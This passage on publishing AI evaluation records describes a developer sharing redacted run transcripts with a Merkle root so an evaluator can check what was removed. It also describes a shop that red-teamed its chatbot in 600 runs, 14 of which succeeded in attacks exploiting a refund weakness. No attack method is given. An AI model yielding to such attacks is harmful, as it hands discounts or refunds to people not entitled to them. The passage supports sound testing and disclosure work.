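A developer could both publish a run's configuration, counts and redacted transcript and let an evaluator inspect the full record. If the developer also published a Merkle root of the original record, the evaluator could confirm that she had received the same record and that every passage in the public version came from it. She could then report whether the developer had removed only passwords and personal data, or also passages whose removal changed what the run appeared to show.

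A simpler arrangement would be enough for the shop. It could keep the records of all 600 runs for as long as the chatbot is in service, let the model's developer read the 14 successful attacks, and publish a description of the refund weakness after fixing it. The customers' orders in the test were invented, so the shop could share most of the transcripts without revealing any real customer's data. It would only have to remove the discount code from the transcripts or change the code before sharing them.
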